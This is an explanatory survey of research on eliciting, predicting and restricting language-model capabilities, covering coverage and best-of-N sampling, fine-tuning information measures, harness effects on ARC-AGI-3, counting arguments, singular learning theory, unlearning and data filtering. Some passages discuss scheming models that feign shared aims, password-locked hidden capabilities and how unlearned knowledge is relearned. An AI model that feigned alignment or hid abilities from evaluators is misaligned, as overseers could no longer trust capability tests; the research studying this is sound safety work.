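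Good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to succeed. Cov_M is the coverage profile at level M, measured against any reference way of answering, such as an expert's. If Cov_M is at most one half and the model gets at least 2M ln(1/ε) attempts, its average score is at most Cov_M + ε below the expert's. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes 922 attempts. If the model gives 5 percent of the expert's answers less than a hundredth of the probability the expert gives them, it will score at most 6 percentage points below the expert.

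Chen and colleagues also prove that good coverage is necessary, but only in the worst case. For any model and any N, there is a grading rule under which best-of-N sampling falls short of the expert by at least half of Cov_2N. The rule in the proof accepts only answers the model rarely gives. Real graders are often more lenient, so a model that would almost never write the expert's program can still pass by writing a different program that works.

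### From loss to number of attempts

A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage:

Cov_N ≤ KL/ln(N/e), for N greater than e.

Every answer that counts towards Cov_N adds at least ln N to the average of ln(p/q). Answers to which the model gives too much probability pull the average down, and subtracting 1 from ln N, which gives ln(N/e), is enough to allow for them. It follows that a developer who can tolerate a shortfall of ε needs roughly

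N ≈ exp(KL/ε)

attempts, provided the data themselves contain good answers often enough. With a KL divergence of 2 nats and ε = 0.1, this is e^20, or about 485 million. (The approximation drops a factor of e, and the exact bound asks for 1.3 billion.) Model B shows that the figure is not just an artefact of the proof, because it really would need hundreds of millions of attempts at its tenth question.

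The divergence adds up over tokens, so an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer. The formula then requires e^100 attempts, or about 2.7 × 10^43. A loss figure therefore guarantees almost nothing about best-of-N sampling on long answers, even if the excess loss per token is very small.

Coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is infinite. Suppose a coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average, and a model learns its probabilities from 500 tosses. There is a 61 percent chance that none of them is heads, in which case the model gives heads a probability of zero and the KL divergence is infinite. But heads has a true probability of only 0.001, so Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is.

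Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with path-finding puzzles. They trained small transformers on paths through 8, 16 or 24 layers of points. A few percent of the puzzles were too hard to learn from the available examples. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, because every extra choice in the hard puzzles added to it, but the coverage profile did not grow. They also prove that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, with a guarantee that does not explicitly depend on the length of the answer. The theorem applies to the model that fits the training data best, not to an arbitrary network with the same loss, and it assumes that the model's design can represent the true distribution.

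### When loss improves and coverage worsens

Chen and colleagues built another version of the path task to make loss and coverage conflict. Each puzzle had four valid paths, but the data always used a particular one. In 90 percent of the puzzles, that path followed a rule about odd and even numbers, and in the other 10 percent it followed the opposite rule. Which rule applied depended on a feature of the puzzle that was too complicated for the model to learn. They pretrained the model on equal numbers of both kinds of puzzle, along with a third kind, and then tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. During tuning, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then got worse.

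A simplified case shows why. A model that can't tell the two kinds of puzzle apart reaches its lowest loss, 0.33 nats per puzzle, by giving the common rule's path a probability of 0.9 and the rare rule's path 0.1. A model that gives each path 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. With one attempt, the lower-loss model finds the right path 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the other. But with eight attempts, the lower-loss model succeeds 95.7 percent of the time and the other 99.6 percent, because the lower-loss model gives the rare rule's path too little probability to try it often.

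In the real experiment, KL divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N. The model was tiny and the researchers designed the mixture to make the two measures conflict, so the result shows that such a conflict is possible, not that it is common in large models.

Like the KL divergence, coverage depends on the unknown probabilities behind the data, so nobody can measure it directly on ordinary text. It can be measured when a model learns from another model whose probabilities are available. For other cases, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between saved versions of a model. The developer compares each version with every other, counting the held-out answers to which the other version assigns at least N times as much probability, and then picks the version whose highest count is lowest. In the path task, this method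 gave a better starting point for repeated sampling than picking the version with the lowest KL divergence.

The theory also assumes that the data contain correct answers. Suppose 10 percent of the data's answers to a question are correct, and a share ε of all the data's answers are at least N/10 times less likely under the model than in the data. The error after about N attempts can then be ten times ε. If none of the data's answers are correct, matching the data closely doesn't guarantee that the model will ever answer correctly. Chen and colleagues also assume that people ask the finished system the same kinds of question as appeared in pretraining, but real users may not.

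### Bringing out a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so a model that improves afterwards may have learned a new skill or begun to use one it already had. In either case, the model can get the same failing score before tuning. Harding and Sharadin treated it as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability if it needed very little tuning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure "very little" in bits.

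They record the model's loss on each tuning example just before it trains on that example, add up these losses over the first pass through the data, and subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = Σ loss on example i − n × final test loss.

If a model has losses of 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits on four examples during tuning, and the finished model loses 0.5 bits on each new one, the result is 7 − (4 × 0.5) = 5 bits. This is how much information from the examples the model can now use on new cases. When the answers in the tuning data are random, the result is about zero, because memorising them does not help with new cases.

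A pretrained model given "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably continue with "4", with "2 × 2" or with a remark that this is a simple addition problem. If it assigns the three equal probability, a single worked example supplies log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information about which one is wanted. That may be enough to make it answer every later sum with a number, because it could already add. Teaching a model a new ability usually takes far more examples. If a task requires 100 separate facts and each example shows one of them at random, the model needs 519 examples on average to see them all.

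*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion study, applies the measure to several families of models on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from one example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead limits how many parameters tuning may change. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the pretrained model and a fully tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. If each parameter has 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is hardly enough to hold a new skill, so most of what the tuned model used must have been in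 the network already.

These results make it harder to treat a model's failure on a capability test as evidence of safety. If a dangerous skill is a few bits away, someone with one good example and little computing power may be able to bring it out, and no one could tell this from the pretraining loss. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have repeatedly found hidden capabilities in models, sometimes long after their release. To compare methods for finding them, they trained models to reveal an ability only when the prompt contains a password, so they knew that each model had a hidden ability.

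A large excess description length does not prove that a skill was absent. Donoway and colleagues stress that the measure depends on the training method, and a better learning rate or clearer examples might have brought out the same skill with a lower value. They also recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, because early gains can come from learning the expected answer format.

### More pretraining, worse tuning

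Extra pretraining can also make the later stages harder. Chen and colleagues cite several papers showing that a better next-token predictor does not always become a better finished model, including *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer and colleagues, 2025). They also cite work in which the best starting point for reinforcement learning was sometimes a version of the model saved partway through tuning on worked examples.

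In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, longer training helped even after the loss had stopped falling. Most of those experiments left the network frozen, so training on the later task could not disturb what it had learned. Fine-tuning does change the network, so extra pretraining could improve the activations while making the network harder to adjust. Falling coverage is another possible explanation, at least when the next stage relies on sampling. Neither explanation gives developers a loss value at which to stop pretraining.

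### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more probable. When the grader only marks complete answers right or wrong, the model has to produce a right answer before it can learn from one. A model with a 1 percent chance of success will succeed once in a hundred attempts on average, but a model with a one in a billion chance has only a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding at all in a million attempts. This is the main reason to think that reinforcement learning improves abilities the pretrained model already has and adds few new ones.

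Chen and colleagues say there is ample evidence that current methods can fail without coverage, citing 2025 papers by Yue and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, among others. In the same papers, a model's results with best-of-N sampling strongly indicated how well it would do after reinforcement learning. More recent work is consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues compressed the change from tuning into very few numbers, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had added much new knowledge to the network. The study of randomly chosen parameters also reports that its pattern extends to reasoning models.

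None of this sets a limit on reinforcement learning in general. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and reached superhuman strength at chess, because playing against itself kept giving it wins to learn from. A model can sometimes learn from hard problems too, if the grader rewards progress. Suppose a proof needs four steps and the model has a 1 percent chance of finding each one. It would complete the proof about once in 100 million attempts, but if the grader rewards each step separately, about a hundred attempts are enough to start learning each step. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear what minimal conditions reinforcement learning needs, so poor coverage in a pretrained model has not been proven to limit what the tuned model can do.

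Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly fail someone who asks once, but with 30,000 attempts and a reliable grader to pick out a correct answer, it succeeds about 95 percent of the time. If the grader counts as a tool, the model had the ability before reinforcement learning; otherwise, training added it. The distinction matters less for misuse, because either way training gives a solution at the first attempt to people who have neither a grader nor the money for 30,000 attempts.

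### What tuned models reach in practice

Theory settles little here, but we can look at how well post-trained models have performed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected about 5,000 existing results for openly available models and tested some 2,000 more. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the compute used to pretrain the underlying model, such that 98 percent of the models should fall below it. The curve estimates what good post-training can achieve with a given amount of pretraining.

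At 10^24 operations, somewhat more than Chinchilla's training took, the estimates are 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions; 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; and 54 percent on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. Pretrained models already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions, so post-training raised scores most there. Larger pretrained models quite often scored worse than smaller ones, whereas the best tuned models improved much more consistently with computation.

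To test whether the curves hold over time, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, between 96 and 100 percent of the newer models fell below the old curve, close to the intended 98 percent. In mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the old curve, and the curve kept rising for the same amount of pretraining computation, so an early curve would have failed as a ceiling within months. Better post-training could explain the rise, but so could better pretraining data.

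Zhang and colleagues describe the curves as empirical envelopes, which depend on the methods in use at the time. About 2 percent of models lie above the curves by design, and a new kind of training could move the curves up. Knowing the computation also helps only modestly by one measure. The share of newer models below a curve differed from the intended 98 percent by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant limit that ignored computation.

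### One model in two harnesses

A test of a finished system also measures the harness, the software around the network that controls what information the model receives and keeps between steps. The harness can matter a lot, as it does on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The model has to work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

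In September 2026, the foundation behind the benchmark tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, each at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The best score was 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue them.

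| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model, with one pretraining loss, produced all twelve scores. Raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score in the Standard harness but made almost no difference in the other, so the benefit of extra thinking depended on the harness. The better results also cost less, at about $19,000 for the run that scored 99.9 percent and $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7 percent.

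Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the likely mechanism. It reports that the official harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the foundation's results for Astra point the same way.

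Comparisons between models are misleading if the models ran in different harnesses. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's earlier coverage and gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. ARC Prize now plans to publish Standard harness results, which compare models on equal terms, alongside results that show what each model can do with its maker's own tools.

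The higher figure is more relevant for a safety test, because a model's capabilities include what it can do with suitable tools. An evaluator who tried only the Standard harness at low effort would have recorded 17.5 percent for a model that scored 98 percent with the kind of features OpenAI already used in ChatGPT.

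## Why is it hard to pick out a mind with exactly the capabilities wanted?

Suppose a developer wants a network that can find and repair security flaws in programs but can't help anyone design a pathogen. Some setting of a large network's parameters very probably gives this combination, but the developer has no way of going straight to it. The usual explanation for this consists of five claims:

1. The space of possible minds is enormous.
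2. Training selects networks by their behaviour on the data, and many different networks behave alike there.
3. Which of these networks training reaches depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Developers influence this bias but do not specify it.
4. Capabilities share parts, so a wanted capability brings others with it.
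5. Nobody can yet read a list of capabilities off a network's parameters.

Few people deny that the space is enormous. The dispute is mostly about what its size implies for the networks that training actually finds.

### How many minds are possible?

In 1984, the philosopher Aaron Sloman described a space of possible minds with many divisions, instead of a single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2008 essay, which Gyges quotes and criticises in *Counting Arguments and AI*. Yudkowsky considers every mind that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, which allows about 2^(10^12) minds. A claim about all of them, such as "every intelligent mind is curious", therefore has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true.

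The huge space of possible minds is a good reason not to assume that every mind resembles ours, but we can't infer from it which minds anyone will build. Gyges points out that almost all strings of a trillion bits are not minds, and that developers do not draw strings at random. They start from text written by people and from earlier systems whose properties they can study. Gyges compares this with evolution. A random string of amino acids would almost never be a protein for seeing green, but the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent similar, so a modest number of mutations can turn one into the other. A step-by-step search can succeed in a huge space if working solutions lie close together.

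Arguments from the size of a space can also rule out things that already exist. Gyges describes a 2024 paper in which van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. In Gyges's account, their main argument is that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations, too many for any learner to do better than chance. The same reasoning would rule out phone autocorrect. A network with 62.5 billion 16-bit parameters takes up a trillion bits. Developers therefore already search spaces as large as Yudkowsky's and find networks that work.

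### Sixteen million functions with zero loss

Even in a much smaller space, many functions can have the same training loss. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, and a function can answer yes or no to each. Suppose a developer wants the function that answers yes exactly when at least five of the bits are 1, and trains a network on 1,000 of the strings until it gives every correct answer a probability of 1. The loss is then zero, but it would be zero for any function that is right about those 1,000 strings. Each of the other 24 strings could have either answer, so 2^24, or 16,777,216, functions have zero loss, including the one the developer wants.

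A function picked at random from these would get 12 of the 24 unseen strings right on average. Only 12,951 of the functions, fewer than one in a thousand, get 20 or more right. Testing the network on an unseen string only halves the number of functions it could have learned. If it passes tests on 12 of the strings, 4,096 functions remain.

With ten bits, the developer could test all 24 strings. A language model has too many possible inputs for this. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different texts of 20 tokens, so even a corpus of nine trillion tokens contains almost none of them. Like the 24 strings, nearly every possible prompt is therefore absent from the training data.

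The example counts functions, and many networks can compute the same function. A layer of 40 neurons, for instance, can be arranged in about 8 × 10^47 orders, all of which give the same outputs if each neuron keeps its connections. Other networks reach the same answers by different methods. A developer can ignore the order of the neurons but needs to know what the network would answer on strings that nobody has tried.

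### Why training does not usually pick a bad one

Belrose and Pope (2024) attack arguments of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They focus on one that Joe Carlsmith discusses in his report *Scheming AIs*. According to this argument, training will probably produce a model that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can later pursue its own. The reason given is that many different goals would lead a model to pretend, while only a few are the goals developers want.

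Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never learn anything general. They cite an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with the examples. The share of these functions that get more than half of the other sums right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet the network learned to add numbers it had not seen. Counting functions also suggests that larger networks, which can represent more bad functions, should do worse on new cases, but wider networks usually do better.

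Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training image classifiers with an extra objective that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training images but less than 53 percent accurate on new ones, where guessing gives 50 percent. An ordinary network with the same training accuracy got 98.5 percent of new images right, even though many networks that did badly on new images lay close to it in parameter space.

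Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats all possibilities as equally likely unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with a classic puzzle about the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if we pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random. Similarly, "a random network with zero loss" has no definite meaning until we specify whether to draw from functions, programs or parameter settings.

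### A bias towards simple functions

Choosing a network's parameters at random gives a very different result from choosing a function at random. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied yes-or-no functions of seven bits, which have 128 possible inputs. They took a network with ten layers of 40 neurons, set its parameters at random 100 million times, and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by compressing the list of its 128 answers.

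A given simple function came up far more often than a given complex one. A function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits, so a 20-bit function was about 2^80 times more likely than a 100-bit one. But there are about 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions, so every level of complexity is about equally likely overall.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the inputs, which leaves 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, functions that fit. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The trained networks did well if the target function was simple and badly if it was complex. To check whether the bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing the spread of the networks' initial parameters. These networks also reached zero error on the training inputs, but they did much worse on new inputs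 when the target was simple. Developers choose this spread, so they can clearly influence inductive bias.

An idealised version of this bias gives each function in the ten-bit example a probability proportional to 2^(−K). We assume that the wanted rule is the simplest one that fits. A function that follows the rule except on one unseen string needs about 10 more bits to specify that string, so it is 1,024 times less likely. If we describe each of the 16,777,215 wrong functions by listing its exceptions in this way, their combined probability is only about 2.4 percent of the right function's.

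Defenders of counting arguments have replied to Belrose and Pope that a proper count gives this result too. Suppose a program is 100 bits long and the rule takes up 20 of them. The remaining 80 bits can be anything, so 2^80 programs compute the rule. If the rule with one exception takes up 30 bits, only 2^70 programs compute it. Counting programs therefore favours simple functions. On this view, the argument about overfitting goes wrong by counting each function once, which doesn't favour simple functions, and an argument that counts the right things might still succeed.

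### Which simple function?

Training favours simple functions, but a developer cannot tell from this bias which simple function it will reach. The ten-bit example is unusually easy because the network saw 98 percent of the strings. When the data rule out fewer functions, several simple ones may fit, and the intended one may not be the simplest. For example, matching words, as BERT did, was an easier rule than logical inference and worked well enough on the standard tests. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end anyway.

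In the experiments with seven bits, networks trained from 1,000 starting points reached many different functions that fit the training inputs perfectly. For the networks with the stronger bias, the function reached most often was typically simpler than the target. So a strong bias can also lead training to miss a function because it is not simple enough.

Belrose and Pope themselves warn that "simplicity" is ambiguous and that which notion matters for networks is unclear. They also claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want, since it would otherwise have no economic value. This understates the developers' role. When a network generalises badly, they change the data or the settings and train again, so the networks on the market reflect these corrections as well as the bias.

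### A random network and the network that training finds

Counting arguments can support two different conclusions. One is that a random network with low loss would be unsuitable. This is true if every function is equally likely, but no training method works that way. The other is that nobody can specify in advance the network that training will find. This could be true even if training gave the same result every time.

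There is evidence that separate training runs have a good deal in common. In 2018, Draxler and colleagues found continuous paths through parameter space between separately trained networks, along which the loss stays low. Moschella and colleagues reported in 2022 that different models, even with different training data, can develop internal representations so similar that one model can use another's without further training. These findings count against the idea that training is chaotic and that each run produces an unrelated mind. But the networks may still disagree on some inputs, since a path with a low loss on ordinary data may pass through networks that behave differently on other data.

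Predictable training results also don't let a developer freely choose a network's capabilities. If ten training runs on the same corpus all produce a network that can write malware, the developer can confidently predict that the eleventh will too. But the developer may not know which change to the corpus or the settings would remove that ability and leave everything else intact.

Belrose and Pope suggest predicting a model's goals from the behaviour its training data illustrate, and one could predict capabilities the same way. This works reasonably well for common abilities in familiar situations. But they acknowledge that the data may contain many conflicting patterns, and that which of them will dominate in new situations is an open question. Gyges likewise expects trouble if researchers misjudge how much a new system differs from those they understand. So neither objection to counting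 arguments provides a method for specifying a network's capabilities.

### Why equal loss does not mean equal preference

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of simplicity more precise. It describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and gives more weight to those that predict the data well. The free energy of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the total weight of its settings, so the learner prefers regions with low free energy. With n training examples,

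free energy ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region. The number λ, known as the local learning coefficient, measures the effective complexity of the solution there.

The λ log n in the formula comes from the volume of settings close to the lowest loss. After n examples, a setting whose loss is c above the region's lowest has e^(−nc) times the weight of the best setting, so only settings with c below about 1/n matter much. The volume of settings within c of the lowest loss is proportional to c^λ. If λ is 2, halving c leaves a quarter of the volume, and if λ is 10, about a thousandth. At c = 1/n the volume is proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of n^(−λ) is λ log n.

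Suppose two regions have the same loss, with λ = 100 in one and λ = 150 in the other. After a million examples, the learner gives the simpler region 1,000,000^50, or 10^300, times as much weight. The more complex region would get more weight only if its loss were lower by more than 0.0007 nats per example. After 10,000 examples, the difference would have to exceed 0.046 nats. As data accumulate, the learner can therefore move from a simple solution to a more complex one with a slightly lower loss.

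The theory explains how two networks with the same loss can differ greatly in how likely training is to produce them. But λ is a single number that doesn't specify what a network computes, so two solutions with the same loss and the same λ could have different abilities. Ordinary training also only roughly resembles Bayesian learning, because it follows the slope of the loss from one starting point and does not explore the whole space.

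### Choosing between checkpoints

Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, used free energy to predict which saved versions of a network would adapt best to new tasks. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 64 classes of images, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. They then fine-tuned the resulting networks on 20 classes that the networks had never seen.

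By the end of pretraining, the training losses were often too similar to distinguish the better versions from the worse ones. The estimated free energy did distinguish them, and lower values went with higher accuracy after tuning. The correlation was −0.82 when the network had plenty of examples of the new classes, and −0.89 when it had only five examples of each of five classes. Two other measures of the pretrained networks had weaker correlations, between −0.19 and −0.77. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that, among language models with the same loss, flatter ones do better after tuning.

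Munn and Wei also prove that a low free energy in pretraining limits the free energy on a later task, if the solution is no more complex for the task than for the pretraining data. But the limit multiplies the excess pretraining loss by M, the largest ratio between an example's probability in the task and its probability in the pretraining data. M is the inverse of the task share γ in the theorem about sorting texts, so the guarantee is again weak for rare tasks. M is infinite if the task includes something that never occurs in pretraining, as when a network is pretrained only on horses and then has to classify cars.

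The method selects a network that adapts well in general, so it doesn't help a developer who wants one ability and not another. The network may adapt just as easily to an unwanted task. Munn and Wei's experiments also used only image networks, and they note that free energy is still difficult to estimate for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

### How much of parameter space does a trained network occupy?

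The volume hypothesis is the idea that training favours solutions with more volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think that its strongest version, in which training samples exactly as a Bayesian learner would, is probably false. They find it more plausible that training at least chooses between whole low-loss regions roughly according to their size.

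To measure the region around a trained network, Scherlis and Belrose move its parameters in a random direction until the KL divergence from the original network reaches 0.01 nats, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the volume. This is difficult because volume depends on the distance raised to the power of the number of parameters. With 31 million parameters, a 1 percent longer distance makes the volume about 10^134,000 times larger. The few directions with very long distances therefore account for almost all the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by using information from the training algorithm to sample flatter directions more often.

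For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability that randomly initialised parameters would land in the region around the trained parameters where the model behaves the same way is about one in 10^360,000,000. By comparison, the chance of guessing one particular atom in the observable universe is about one in 10^80. The estimate leaves out distant settings that also behave the same way, but clearly nobody could find such a model by guessing. Training can still find one because it improves the parameters step by step. The choice between two solutions depends on the ratio of their volumes, which can be large even when both volumes are tiny.

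Scherlis and Belrose also compared an ordinary image classifier with a poisoned one. The poisoned network's region was larger for much of training, but it became smaller after about 30,000 steps, when the network's performance on new images also fell clearly behind. The difference in size was visible even when they used only training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. The volume around a network can therefore contain information about its behaviour on new inputs that its outputs on the training data don't.

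They consider their results broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. A direct test would measure how many starting points lead to each trained behaviour. They hope volume estimates will eventually help detect hidden behaviour. For now, a small volume suggests that a network has learned something complicated, without showing what it is.

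### Can a system be strong at one thing and weak at the rest?

Chess engines play better than any person and can do nothing else. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo starts by observing that systems far less general than people had expected have solved several of AI's grand challenges, including chess. This shows that at least some impressive abilities can be separated from others.

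Some abilities overlap much more than others. A system that repairs security flaws has to read code, understand how an operating system works, and foresee what an attacker could do. Finding a flaw and explaining how it works is also a large part of an attacker's job. The system needs little knowledge of biology, so it should be easier to build a security expert that knows nothing about pathogens than one that can't attack computers.

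One dispute concerns alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. In late 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the difficulty of alignment in online conversations. Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, then went over the debate in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), with corrections from Ngo. Shah summarised one of Ngo's proposals as building narrow systems that do alignment research better than people but do not make long-term plans in the real world.

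Yudkowsky called this implausible. He argued that such systems would be dangerous because of the power of the work itself, however they did it. He wrote that asking for a system weak enough to be safe and strong enough to save the world was like asking for "nonwet water". Ngo objected to the word "narrow" because he meant any system without enough general intelligence and agency to destroy the world, which could include quite general systems that only answer questions. He supported his view that not every generally intelligent system could destroy the world by pointing out that people have general intelligence too.

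The disagreement became clearer when Shah and Yudkowsky discussed what the help would be. Yudkowsky distinguished a system that assists with literature reviews, which would be safe but too weak to matter, from a superhuman system that delivers a complete theory of alignment, which would be powerful enough to kill everyone. Between these, he placed tools that translate parts of a network's parameters into human language. Shah said he meant these tools, and thought a system could know a great deal about how a network's activations relate to human concepts without being very general. Yudkowsky expected the tools to be insufficient, because people could have better evidence that a system is planning to kill them and still not know how to build one that isn't. He did not claim that the tools would be dangerous. Shah concluded that they really disagreed about how hard it is to align such networks.

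The exchange therefore makes it plausible that the ability to do alignment research gets harder to separate from dangerous abilities as it becomes stronger and broader, but it doesn't show that they are inseparable at every level. Shah expects systems to progress gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deeper planning. If so, they may be useful and still safe for a long time. He thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change, which would shorten or eliminate that period.

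Neither side had a measure of how separable two abilities are. The excess description length that Donoway and colleagues propose could provide one, by measuring how much information a network with the wanted ability needs to acquire the unwanted one. By that measure, repairing flaws and exploiting them would be hard to separate if a single example were enough to teach a network that repairs flaws to exploit them.

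### No list of capabilities in the parameters

All this would matter less if developers could tell from a network's parameters what it can do. They could then train many networks in different ways, reject those with unwanted abilities, and keep one with the right combination, if any of the runs had produced it.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares (2023) wrote that researchers mostly lacked an understanding of networks precise enough to predict their strange errors. He suggested a demanding test of such understanding, which is whether researchers can write small programs by hand that do part of what a trained network does and that nobody previously knew how to write.

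Soares also expects that looking inside networks will reveal a tangle of coincidences and makeshift solutions, and that whoever untangles it will find ways to make the system more capable before finding ways to direct it. He presents this as a guess, and it may not hold for every ability. Someone who located a network's knowledge of pathogens, for instance, might be able to remove it without learning how to improve the rest. But if he is generally right, this research will help others build more capable systems before it lets a careful developer leave a capability out.

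## Can training be arranged to include or leave out a chosen capability?

Developers decide what text a network learns from, though they can't read its abilities off its parameters. Someone who wants a model that knows no virology can keep virology out of the training text, try to delete the knowledge after training, or confine it during training to a part of the network that they can remove later. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on harmless stand-ins such as medicine or general biology.

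The usual check is a relearning test, in which researchers fine-tune the restricted model on text about the missing subject and record how much text it needs to catch up with an unrestricted model. A few examples can bring out an existing skill but seldom teach a new one, so fast relearning suggests that the knowledge was still in the network.

### Deleting knowledge after training

Unlearning trains a finished model further to damage one kind of knowledge. RMU, a widely used method, pushes the network's internal activations towards a random direction on text about the unwanted subject and keeps them close to their original values on other text. Another method, circuit breaking, makes the activations on unwanted text as unrelated as possible to their original values.

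Both methods lower test scores, but the effect doesn't last. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, then used RMU to remove its knowledge of biology. After fine-tuning on 13 million tokens of biology text, the model could again predict such text as well as an ordinary model. That was less than a tenth of the about 137 million biology tokens in the original corpus.

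In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking, an unlearning method, quickly stopped working even when they fine-tuned the model on general Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. That text could hardly have taught the model about biological threats, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model after unlearning.

Developers can try to make unlearning last through distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the unlearned network's output probabilities. The new network never receives the old parameters, so it shouldn't inherit knowledge that the outputs no longer reveal. Lee and colleagues tried this in 2025, and Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments stopped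 at 500 million parameters and 500 steps of relearning. The developer also has to train a second network from scratch.

### Keeping documents out of the corpus

Filtering removes documents about the subject from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. They used a language model to collect key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The list had around 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the work. The stronger of their two filters dropped every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, the weaker filter used a classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation.

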